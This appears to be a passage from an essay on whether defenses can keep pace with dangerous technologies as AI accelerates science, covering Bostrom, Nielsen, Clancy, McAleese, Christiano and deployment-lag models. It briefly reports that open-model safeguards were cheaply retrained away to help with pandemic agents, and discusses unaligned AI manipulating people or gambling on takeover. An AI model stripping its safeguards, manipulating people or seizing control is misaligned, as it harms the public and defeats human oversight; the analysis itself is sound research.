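Type 0 covers accidents that even well-coordinated people would have risked because they misjudged the danger. Bostrom cites Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, as evidence that experts make such mistakes. Scientists had calculated a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would react. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Type 0 is a transition risk, whereas a Type 1 technology creates a state risk that lasts until a defense makes the technology harmless.

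### Counting the people who could do it

The main obstacle to making biological weapons has been skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a 2014 book, cited in Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, that would-be attackers have had more trouble doing the biology than obtaining the materials. Clancy expects AI tutoring to make the skills easier to learn. He is less sure how much it can help, because some laboratory skill is tacit, never written down for a model to learn.

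As skills spread, the danger grows even if nobody becomes more malicious. Suppose that N groups are both capable and willing, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

| Capable and willing groups | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Chance within ten years |
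|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% |

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, 5 million capable people would include about five who were also willing, and 500 million would include about 500. If each of them counts as one group, a technology that spread from 5 million people to 500 million would move the world from the top row of the table to the bottom.

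The groups' chances of success may not be independent. If all 500 had to buy DNA from the same few companies, careful screening of orders could stop nearly all of them. If they all followed the same recipe and it didn't work, none would succeed. So the table overstates the danger when all the groups depend on the same difficult step.

Bostrom doubts that making people less malicious would help much. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to devastate civilization, might remove only 5 or 10% of the Type 1 risk, because nobody knows how many of them a given black ball would require. If each could kill a million people, it would take a thousand times as many of them as if each could kill a billion. Halving the residual prevents the devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude,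 so if the number required could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual prevents the devastation in 5 to 10% of cases.

This reasoning assumes that nearly everyone who tries succeeds. In the table, success is rare, and cutting the number of groups from 500 to 250 lowers the yearly chance from 39% to 22%. Reducing the number of people with the means and motive therefore helps most while the technology is still hard to use.

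### How quickly AI capability spreads

Researchers can measure how long an AI capability takes to reach the public. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests and cut off users. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. This is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since October 2025.

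Newer results for particular skills show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months in September for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The analysis *how far behind are open models*, which compared public and private benchmarks, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's general figure, the lag would be nearly eight months.

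Even eight months is short for any defense that needs factories or new laws, and the delay would leave an exposure window, in which attackers have the capability and defenders are not ready. But the lag between open and closed models is only one factor in how soon someone could misuse a capability. A user might trick a closed model into helping sooner, while someone with an open model may still need a laboratory. If AI speeds up research, a four-month lag could also cover much more progress than it does now, which would give closed developers a larger lead to use for defense.

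### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

If capable AI spreads this quickly, making one company's system safe may not protect people for long. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes this point central to his argument against treating alignment as the main goal. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He published the work in April 2025 and added a postscript answering objections that June.

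Nielsen argues that deep understanding of reality is dual-use. Quantum mechanics helped lead to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the danger. A superintelligence would bring much more understanding, and might find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one today. His candidates include an engineered virus, mirror bacteria (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules), and a very simple nuclear bomb that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor said was possible but declined to describe. Without superintelligence, people might take centuries to find such a recipe, or never find it.

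Nielsen acknowledges in the postscript that this idea is more extreme than Bostrom's, since a black ball could be expensive and difficult to make. Bostrom also counts far smaller disasters.

Nielsen uses fire, which one person can start for free, to counter the common intuition that destruction on this scale must be expensive. He cites an estimate that fire caused $55 billion in losses in the United States in 2014, even though the country spent $273 billion on protection against it. Fire shows that a tiny input can do great damage, but also that a society can live with a danger anyone can cause if it spends enough on defense. The comparison with a contagious pathogen is limited, however, because a fire stops when it runs out of fuel, while a pathogen travels with the people it infects.

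Nielsen expects some people to build systems that will reveal a recipe for ruin, which is his response to the common argument that an aligned superintelligence would refuse. He accepts that a single system might refuse. But guardrails depend on what people agree to forbid, and armies, companies and open-source developers will disagree about that, whereas developers can check a system's understanding against reality. Guardrails are also cheap to remove. In a 2023 study that Nielsen cites, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to give far more help with obtaining pandemic agents. Nielsen sees one exception, in which a single organization with an aligned superintelligence gains total dominance and nobody else can build one.

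Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes that he is wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. This made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, governments and the media, and its success helped set off the race to build superintelligence. Nielsen expects later alignment techniques to make more powerful systems attractive to customers too, and so to bring them sooner. He calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety" because companies have their own reasons to pay for it. They have much less reason to pay for stopping the spread of dangerous technologies.

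The ChatGPT example shows that alignment helped one product succeed. Whether this raised the total risk depends on how much later comparable systems would have arrived without that help and how much more dangerous they would have been, and Nielsen estimates neither. He also grants that safe superintelligence requires aligned superintelligence, so his argument is mainly about where one more researcher should work. An aligned AI could still speed up defenses, as P3 requires, but people would also need to control access to other powerful systems.

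Nielsen reports an objection from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and his colleague at the Astera Institute. Byrnes argues that if a "singleton", a single dominant superintelligence, is coming, then alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only part of making the world safe, and that plenty of people will probably always work on it. He adds that alignment research has probably made any singleton arrive sooner while making one less likely, and admits that the issue is very complicated. Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument, at least in his scenario. Companies have good reason to make a chatbot acceptable to customers, but they may not do enough to make a system trustworthy when nobody could overrule it.

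### Whether safety keeps up by itself

According to Nielsen, the best reply is that safety develops along with capability. On this view, people will see smaller problems before they meet a recipe for ruin, and they will respond, as they did to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol. With help from superintelligence, they can control the equipment for making DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences, and rely on the police and intelligence agencies. Nielsen agrees that this approach has worked for thousands of innovations and will keep working in the short term.

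Nielsen argues that institutions need time to adapt and that technology sometimes advances suddenly. For example, Admiral William Leahy, a former teacher of physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that a simple attack can be very hard to defend against.

Leahy's mistake is good evidence that experts can misjudge a new technology. The later history of the bomb supports the other side about as well, because governments that had been unprepared for it still kept it to nine countries over the next seven decades. But the difficulty of making fissile material helped them, and a recipe for ruin is by definition cheap and easy to carry out.

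Clancy offers evidence that research, at least, can respond quickly. Roughly 5% of the scientific papers published after May 2020 were related to covid-19, and researchers started more clinical trials than would be expected given the size of the threat. The forecasters he relies on also think an engineered pandemic that humanity survives is much more likely than one it doesn't, so there may well be a warning. This is encouraging about most pandemics, but a warning helps only if it leaves enough time to build defenses before a worse attack.

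### What a year of science costs and brings

Clancy has also estimated whether faster science is worth its dangers. He uses the model behind the rough odds about biology in the previous section to compare the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. With the pause, people lose some of the income and health that a year of discoveries would have brought. The pause also delays by a year the start of a period when many more people can engineer pathogens. Clancy leaves out dangers from AI, partly because AI companies work outside the academic system he is studying.

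A simplified version of the calculation involves a parent who cares equally about one child and one future grandchild. Let d be the extra yearly chance of dying from an engineered pathogen. An extra year of danger puts both lives at risk, because a child who dies will never have children, so the cost is 2d lifetimes. A year of science makes the grandchild's life better by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. The two sides balance when

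2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d ≈ 0.19%

In the full model, the break-even value is 0.13 to 0.15% a year, depending on how Clancy represents future gains in health. Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, so engineered pathogens would have to kill a larger share than that every year to outweigh the benefits. Clancy estimates the likely mortality from a tournament in which biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, debated existential risks. Both groups' answers imply much lower mortality than the break-even value. From this he estimates that a dollar spent on science does roughly 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

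The possibility of extinction can reverse the result.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of dying, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of extinction, per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| A pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than | 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's global welfare | 95 to 470 years of today's global welfare |

If the experts are right, anyone who expects humanity to have more than about 500 good years ahead should prefer the pause. If the superforecasters are right, a pause makes sense only for people who value the distant future very highly.

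Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being closer to the truth. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower extinction risks. Those most worried about AI also gave natural disasters such as asteroid strikes 14 times the probability that the least worried did, which looks like general pessimism. In an earlier study, experts' midpoint forecasts for 2013 to 2022 added up to 2.75 biological attacks, but only one took place. These are fair reasons to lower the experts' figure, but they don't show by how much. An error of less than threefold in forecasting rare attacks is weak evidence about a disagreement over extinction in which one side's figure is about 140 times the other's. Also, only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

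He then estimates about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. This requires that the experts are right (25%), that the danger depends on discoveries nobody has made yet (50%), and that faster science can't also bring safety sooner (50%). In that case, moving science forward by a year would add the experts' 0.0229% to the chance of extinction. Multiplying that by the 6% chance gives an added risk of about 1 in 70,000. Whether this is acceptable depends on the value of the future and on how much extinction risk faster science would remove in the other cases.

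The benefits in Clancy's model arrive slowly. He assumes that science takes 20 years to become technology in the leading countries and another 54 years to reach the average person, whereas an engineered pathogen could spread around the world in weeks or months. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide, which leaves only a 22% chance that they remain a guide for the full 74 years. If a superintelligence shortened only the first 20 years, the dangers and the benefits would both come sooner, but the benefits would still come 54 years after the dangers. The 54-year estimate is for the general spread of higher incomes and longer lives, however, and people would presumably distribute a vaccine much faster in an emergency.

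## How an aligned superintelligence could keep pace

Defenders can be slow and still succeed if they start early enough. The strongest argument for P3, the premise that an aligned superintelligence would speed up defenses at least as much as dangers, relies on such a head start. The superintelligence would find a danger before anyone misused it and design a countermeasure. It would then help people produce and distribute the countermeasure, and help governments agree on any rules it required. People could remain unprotected if any of these steps failed.

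### Finding dangers before others do

A protecting AI could search for flaws in software, or for changes that would make a virus spread more easily, long before an attacker did. Software companies could let it read their private code, and governments could let it inspect laboratories. It could also work on a very large scale because, as Bostrom noted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), an extra copy of an AI costs almost nothing once the hardware exists.

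The AI would have to be very capable. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that a defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI systems it defends against, because both sides need the same understanding of the field and must search for weaknesses. A security engineer who can find a hole in a program could usually write malware that exploits it. If the thesis is right, a weak AI can't protect the world from a strong one, and any AI that can protect people could also do enormous damage. The post presents the thesis as roughly true but doesn't argue for it at length.

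Attackers need only one weakness that defenders have missed. Suppose that a protecting AI has fixed 99% of the serious flaws in a country's software, and that each attacker finds one flaw at random. One attacker has a 1% chance of finding an unfixed flaw, but the chance that at least one of 100 attackers finds one is 63%.

The post makes an exception for countermeasures that work against a whole category of attacks. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program is free of a certain type of flaw, without having to find each instance. Cleaning indoor air similarly offers some protection against airborne viruses that nobody has identified. Where no such general measure exists, the protecting AI must search for weaknesses more thoroughly than all the attackers together. It must also keep its findings secret, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker as much as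 a defender.

### Designing ahead and active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Nobody could build one, but he thought engineers already knew enough physics to "design ahead" by using computer models to work out devices before they had the tools to make them. He expected automated engineering to speed up this work. Foresight International's review of the book, also titled *Engines of Creation*, connects designing ahead to his belief that competition drives technology forward and nobody can slow it down, so people need more foresight to steer it.

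Drexler's main defensive proposal was the active shield, an artificial immune system against rogue replicators. Joy feared that the shield itself could attack the biosphere. It would have to withstand accidents as well as anything an intelligent enemy could build. Drexler suggested developing it in sealed laboratories, where engineers could build tiny attackers and defenders and improve both until the defenders reliably won. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, credits his book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

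The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) had a different worry from Joy's. He argued in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that an attack usually takes much less sophistication than a defense against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. An essay in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal", but its author had trouble thinking of an alternative and described the one in the essay as insane in its own way.

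A shield that could destroy replicators anywhere would also give its owner great power. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped found, has since proposed in *Defend Against Physical Threats* that active shields be "multipolar", so that no single power would run them. All of this may be irrelevant if assemblers are impossible, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, found no consensus about whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible.

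Designing ahead is useful even without nanotechnology, provided someone can foresee the danger and has models accurate enough to show that a countermeasure would succeed. An engineer can calculate fairly well how much virus an air filter will remove, but nobody can yet calculate whether a new vaccine will have a rare side effect. A superintelligence would presumably let people calculate more in advance, so defenders could do more of their work before an attack.

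### Production and agreement

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. With molecular manufacturing, it could produce a defense almost as soon as it had designed one. It could also save time by imposing the defense without anyone's consent, but people would then be unable to refuse it.

With ordinary factories, the defense arrives in time only if

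design time + production time + distribution time < time until an attack

Suppose that attackers will be ready in 12 months, and that a defense takes 10 months to design, 8 to produce and 4 to distribute. The defense would arrive 10 months late. If AI cuts the design time to a week, it would still arrive a week late. To meet the deadline, people would have to build spare factories in advance or start the work earlier. Software defenses are easier to deliver on time, because a company can send a patch to millions of computers within hours, though their owners still have to install it.

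Reducing some dangers depends more on agreement than on equipment. If two states would each gain by attacking first, for example, a better vaccine or air filter doesn't help. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence could advise on the consequences of major decisions and help coordinate efforts to avoid war. It might find treaty terms that both sides prefer to an arms race, or a way for inspectors to check compliance without learning military secrets.

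This would help rivals who want an agreement but can't find or verify one. It would do much less if one of them expected to win. Both would also have to trust the advice, and a government has good reason to distrust an AI built by a company in a rival country. Each side could consult its own system, but they would still have to agree on what to do if the systems disagreed.

### The order-of-arrival argument

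If a superintelligence could do even some of this work, it would be better to have it before other dangerous technologies arrive. Bostrom made this argument in 2003 about nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, people face the danger of creating it, but it can then help them with the dangers of nanotechnology. In the reverse order, they face the dangers of nanotechnology without that help and, if they survive, the danger of superintelligence as well.

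Yudkowsky also wanted safe AI to come before nanotechnology. He thought safe AI would help considerably with nanotechnology, but couldn't see how nanotechnology would help anyone make AI safe. The powerful computers built with nanotechnology might even make unsafe AI easier to build.

In 2003 Bostrom concluded that people should create superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". In his 2014 book he again argued for building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, but pointed out that arguments for haste assume the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever people build it. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology, the chance of survival is 80%. In the reverse order, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. But if researchers use the extra time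 to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the reverse order gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, slightly better than building superintelligence first.

So the right date depends on what people gain and lose by waiting. A year's delay is worth having if

reduction in AI risk during the year > other existential risk during the year

Strictly, one should multiply the right-hand side by the chance that superintelligence would go well if people built it now, because another catastrophe does less expected harm if AI was likely to destroy humanity anyway. At an AI risk of 50%, this correction halves the expected harm from waiting.

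### McAleese's numbers

Stephen McAleese put numbers on this comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, or perhaps 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment. He thought the risk must be above Toby Ord's 10% estimate for the century, because Ord assumed a serious effort to make AI safe. He also guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, which would solve the problem in about 50 years. He took his figures for other risks from Ord.

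| Other risks during the delay | Risk per year | AI risk removed per year, divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.0001% | 10,000 |
| Natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.003% | About 300 |
| All of these, plus future technologies spread evenly over a century | 0.09% | About 11 |
| The same total, with the risk from future technologies falling within five years | 1.7% in those years | About 0.6 |

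McAleese made the comparisons in the first two rows. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much other risk. The last two rows extend his method to future technologies. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for other dangers from technology, or about 8% in total.

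If that 8% is spread evenly over the century, delay is still clearly better. But synthetic biology might become dangerous over a few years, as skills and equipment spread. If the whole 8% fell within five years, each of those years would add more risk than alignment research removed. Even then, it would be better to wait out those years and let researchers finish their work than to launch superintelligence just before them, unless the AI risk had already fallen below about 8%.

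McAleese thought that another year of delay might reduce the total risk even if nobody could slow the other technologies, but that a delay of several centuries would probably be unwise. He called his inputs very uncertain, but defended them by saying that the risks differ by orders of magnitude. That defense works for asteroids, where delay would still be better if he were wrong by a factor of a thousand, but it is weak once future technologies are included, because an error of a factor of eleven would change the answer. If a year of alignment research removes only a tenth of a point of risk, the risk that delay removes in the third row is nearly equal to the risk it adds.

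His comparison also depends on an aligned superintelligence removing all further existential risk. Nielsen's recipes for ruin are a reason to doubt this, because other people could use other AI systems to find them. If the superintelligence removed only half the danger from future technologies, the gain from having it early would be only half as large.

The estimates of other risks may also be too low. *Superintelligence 27* reports an objection by Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the idea that something must stop nearly all life from spreading visibly through space, since nobody has seen signs of aliens. A rogue AI is a poor candidate for the filter because it might itself spread visibly through space. If the filter lies ahead of us, it is more likely to be some other danger. But it may lie in the past, perhaps in the origin of life, in which case it implies nothing about the years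 before superintelligence.

A similar model by Binder, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Suppose that the risk from launching superintelligence falls by a constant fraction r each year, and that the hazard rate from everything else is h. The best time to launch is when the AI risk, p, has fallen to

p = h / (h + r)

If r is 10% and h is 0.1% a year, p is about 1%. A government that cares mainly about its own survival would accept more danger. If it expected a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed by its enemies, it would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore do harm. A technique that reduced the AI risk from 15% to 5% could persuade this government to launch, even though humanity would be better off waiting.

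### Bostrom on people alive today

The comparison changes if the aim is to help people who are already alive, since nearly all of them will otherwise die of aging or disease within decades. Bostrom adopts this aim in his 2026 paper. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching now instead of never increases life expectancy when

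(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

McAleese's guesses about AI risk give the opposite result in this model. Someone who waits a year has a 2.5% chance of dying during it and missing an even chance of 1,400 more years, an expected loss of 17.5 years. The one-point fall in AI risk adds 14 expected years and the year of ordinary life adds about one more, so waiting is a net loss. Faster safety progress would make a delay worthwhile. If the AI risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its current value each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula would be a little over nine years, until the risk was about 19%.

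Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of his model, researchers keep testing the system during the pause, launching soon if it passes repeatedly and waiting longer if it fails. The best pause is shorter if existing AI systems are meanwhile helping people make bioweapons or raising the risk of war.

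In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The formula also has a disturbing implication. Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such a decision.

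Bostrom deliberately left out future generations, and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He also cites his earlier work showing that very long delays can be best if future people count. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he put off the analysis in terms of existential risk and may never do it. McAleese's comparison is therefore more relevant to humanity's survival, even though its inputs are rough.

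### Whether good AI beats bad AI

These models treat the launch of superintelligence as a single event that either destroys people or makes them safer. If many groups build powerful AI, some of the systems will probably be malicious or misaligned, and the aligned ones will have to hold them off. According to Yudkowsky, a majority of safe systems would be enough if they could protect people from a few unsafe ones and if the first AI anyone builds could not cause a catastrophe by itself. He compared this to human society before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do only limited damage.

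The alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined the idea in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people, with the help of aligned AI, control the other 99%. If people form 99 groups with 1% each, and each group can gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AI, then by symmetry people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. The argument assumes that for every strategy open to the unaligned AI, a group of people with similar resources has one that works about as well. The name comes from proofs that the second player in games such as Hex can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it.

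Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Some arise because alignment is difficult. For example, developers may find it easier to build an AI that pursues a goal they can check, such as making money, than one that pursues what people really want. People might also use an aligned AI poorly. If it always defers to its users, it can't use a strategy they don't understand well enough to approve.

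Other exceptions come from people's bodies and minds. People need air, food and a livable climate, while an unaligned AI might not. It could also manipulate people into misusing their share of the resources. Systems with simple goals might cooperate more easily than people do.

Recklessness is another exception, because the symmetry argument holds only if one side's loss is always the other's gain. Suppose either side can gamble, with a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of destroying everything. The human side values its own victory at 10, a victory by the unaligned AI at 7 because people would at least survive, and destruction at 0. The AI values its own victory at 10 and everything else at 0. If neither side gambles, each has an even chance of winning.

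If people hold back, the AI will gamble, because a 60% chance of victory is better for it than 50%. People's expected payoff is then 0.6 × 7, or 4.2. It is 6 if they gamble first and 7 if they surrender. They do best by surrendering, even though they have the same options as the AI and can move first, because they care more than the AI does about what happens if a gamble fails.

Christiano's argument is also limited to shares of influence, but some attackers want only destruction. If a group with 1% of the world's resources releases a deadly pathogen, the other 99% gain nothing by releasing one too. They need a defense, which may be much harder to produce than the pathogen.

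Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a simpler version of the optimistic argument in a 2024 interview with *TIME*. If someone builds a badly behaved AI, he said, smarter and better-behaved systems will take it down, as the police and the army deal with dangerous people. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, has replied publicly that attackers may have the advantage in some fields. A terrorist could prepare a pathogen in secret and choose when to release it. The defenders would have to identify it and then develop and distribute a treatment while people were dying.

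LeCun's comparison with the police is reasonable for crimes that society can survive. Police catch many murderers only after they have killed, but those arrests still deter others and prevent some later killings. That wouldn't be enough if a single murder could end the world. LeCun's view therefore depends on good systems stopping the worst attacks before they happen, or at least containing them. Bengio's example shows that superior intelligence might not be enough for this, but it doesn't show that attackers would usually win. Defenders who had already installed good air filters and stockpiled protective masks would be in a much stronger position.

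In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues for optimism on the grounds that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. Open societies let people criticize and correct ideas, so they create knowledge faster than their enemies, whose beliefs and institutions suppress criticism. He thinks open societies should use this advantage to stay ahead, and that they would lose it by slowing down.

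Aum Shinrikyo supports his view to some extent. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax failed, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped. Closed groups in which nobody may contradict the leader are probably bad at correcting their mistakes.

But attackers don't have to create knowledge if they can copy it. Open societies publish much of what they learn, and the best open-weight AI models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones. A cult with such a model could use the results of an open society's research without tolerating any criticism itself. Deutsch's argument therefore applies less well to rivals who can copy discoveries than to those who must make their own.

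Deutsch also argues that an innovation can do unlimited good but only finite harm, unless it destroys the growth of knowledge. An existential catastrophe falls under this exception because nobody would be left, or free, to learn from it. Even a society that is ahead of its enemies in almost every field can be exposed to such a catastrophe through one attack it has not prepared for.

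## Why defenses may arrive late

Even if a superintelligence designed a defense within days, people would still have to produce, test, approve and install it. Attackers can skip most of these steps.

### A simple timing model

Suppose that researchers discover a dangerous capability and that defenders start work the same day. D is the time they need to design a defense. P is the deployment lag, the time from a working design to a defense that is in place where people need it. G is the diffusion lag, the time before the capability reaches someone willing to misuse it. The exposure window, during which attackers have the capability and people lack the defense, lasts for

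W = D + P − G

If W is negative, the defense is ready before the attackers are. The figures below (in months) are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Case | D | P | G | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 12 | 12 | 30 | −6 (ready 6 months early) |
| Research and diffusion four times faster | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 7.5 (exposed for 7.5 months) |
| Deployment four times faster as well | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | −1.5 (ready 1.5 months early) |

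In the second row, faster research shortens the design time by nine months, but attackers are ready 22.5 months sooner. The defense now arrives late, even though its designers work four times as fast.

If research and diffusion both speed up by a factor s and deployment doesn't, the window becomes

W = P + (D − G)/s

With the figures in the table, this is 12 − 18/s months. The six-month margin is gone once s reaches 1.5. At higher speeds, the window grows toward 12 months, the full deployment lag. When s is 4, defenders have to cut deployment from 12 months to 4.5 to be ready in time.

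Speed does help when a defense takes longer to design than the danger takes to spread. Suppose D is still 12 months but the capability spreads in 6. The window is 18 months at the original pace and 13.5 months at four times that pace. Faster research cannot bring it below the 12 months that deployment takes.

The problem gets worse if dangers keep coming. Suppose a danger like the first would appear every 24 months at the original pace and every 6 months at the faster pace. Each now exposes people for 7.5 months, so the next one appears before the exposure ends, and people who were never exposed at the original pace are always exposed to at least one danger. This is an example of safety running on calendar time while technology speeds up.

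The most doubtful assumption is that faster research also makes dangers spread faster. If AI cut the time to design a defense to 3 months and the danger still took 30 months to spread, the defense would be ready 15 months early. A weapon might well keep spreading slowly if making it takes rare materials or years of laboratory practice. But anything an AI model can do by itself already spreads fast, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

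The model also treats a defense as either absent or complete, although a half-finished defense often gives some protection. It assumes that defenders start on the day of discovery, but people who foresee a danger can start earlier.

### What makes deployment slow

Volvo began selling cars with the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and the first state law requiring people to wear them came in 1984. The belt hardly needed to improve in those 25 years, but manufacturers had to install it, old cars had to wear out, and drivers who disliked it had to change their habits. People act much faster in an emergency, as they did with the covid-19 vaccines, but the same kinds of delay remain.

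Manufacturing is slow because factories, machines and trained workers take time to assemble. AI could plan a factory, or look for a version of the defense that existing machines can make. Much better robots might eventually speed up construction. Until then, spare factories and stockpiles would probably save more time than better planning.

AI could replace some tests with calculation, though probably not tests for rare or late side effects. It could still choose more promising candidates and run more trials at once, so researchers would have to start over less often.

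Defensive AI tools need testing too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no standard way to assure the quality of AI tools, which makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors where reliability is essential. A hospital, for example, could not accept a defensive tool that shut down its equipment 5% of the time. Attackers can use unreliable tools because they can keep trying. An attacking tool that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries.

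Legal permission can also take months or years. AI could prepare an application in an hour and help officials check it, but public consultations and court appeals take time because people want a chance to object. Governments could hold some of these debates in advance and decide what they would allow in an emergency.

Officials must then decide whether to trust an AI's advice. If it warned that a new pathogen was spreading and advised closing every airport, a government would want to know that the warning was real. A second system from another developer could check the evidence, though both might make the same mistake. A record of good advice would help more, but building one takes time. The problem is worst with a superintelligence, because people may be unable to follow its reasoning.

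Finally, old equipment and holdouts may delay defenses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many organizations struggle with even basic security, so better defensive tools may not be in wide use in time. It also warns of "flash attacks", in which AI breaks into a system in minutes, before any person can respond. AI could write updates for obsolete software and install them automatically if the owners agreed. Machines that can't accept updates would need replacing, which again depends on manufacturing.

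How much the holdouts matter depends on the defense. If half the population has protective masks, that half gets much of the benefit. But if 95% of DNA companies screen their orders for dangerous sequences, an attacker can order from one of the others, so the last company to start screening determines P.

Because several of these steps follow one another, speeding up only some of them has limited value. Suppose the 12 months of deployment consist of 4 months of planning and paperwork and 8 of production and testing. If AI does the planning and paperwork four times as fast, P falls to 9 months, and the window shrinks from 7.5 months to 4.5. Even if planning and paperwork took no time, 3.5 months of exposure would remain.

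Some researchers have argued that AI currently favors attackers, partly because defenders are slow to install fixes, notably in hospitals. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on capture-the-flag competitions without this delay, in which AI agents attack and defend the same computers at the same time and lose points if their own services stop working. Even when defenders got credit only for protection that kept services running, their success rate did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the rate at which attackers broke in. This doesn't show that the two sides were equal, since a small trial can miss a real difference, but it suggests that a good part of the attackers' advantage in real organizations may come from slow deployment.

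### Adaptation buffers

If defenders can't deploy defenses quickly, they have to start sooner. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance drops fast once someone has reached it. A task that takes a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. She thinks trying to permanently stop a given capability from spreading would be oppressive and ineffective.

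Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the delay between when the best models gain a capability and when anyone can get a model that has it. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can prepare. She suggests stockpiling protective equipment, preparing factories to scale up vaccines, and helping the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security. She says that she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures, many of which need no AI, only as a sketch.

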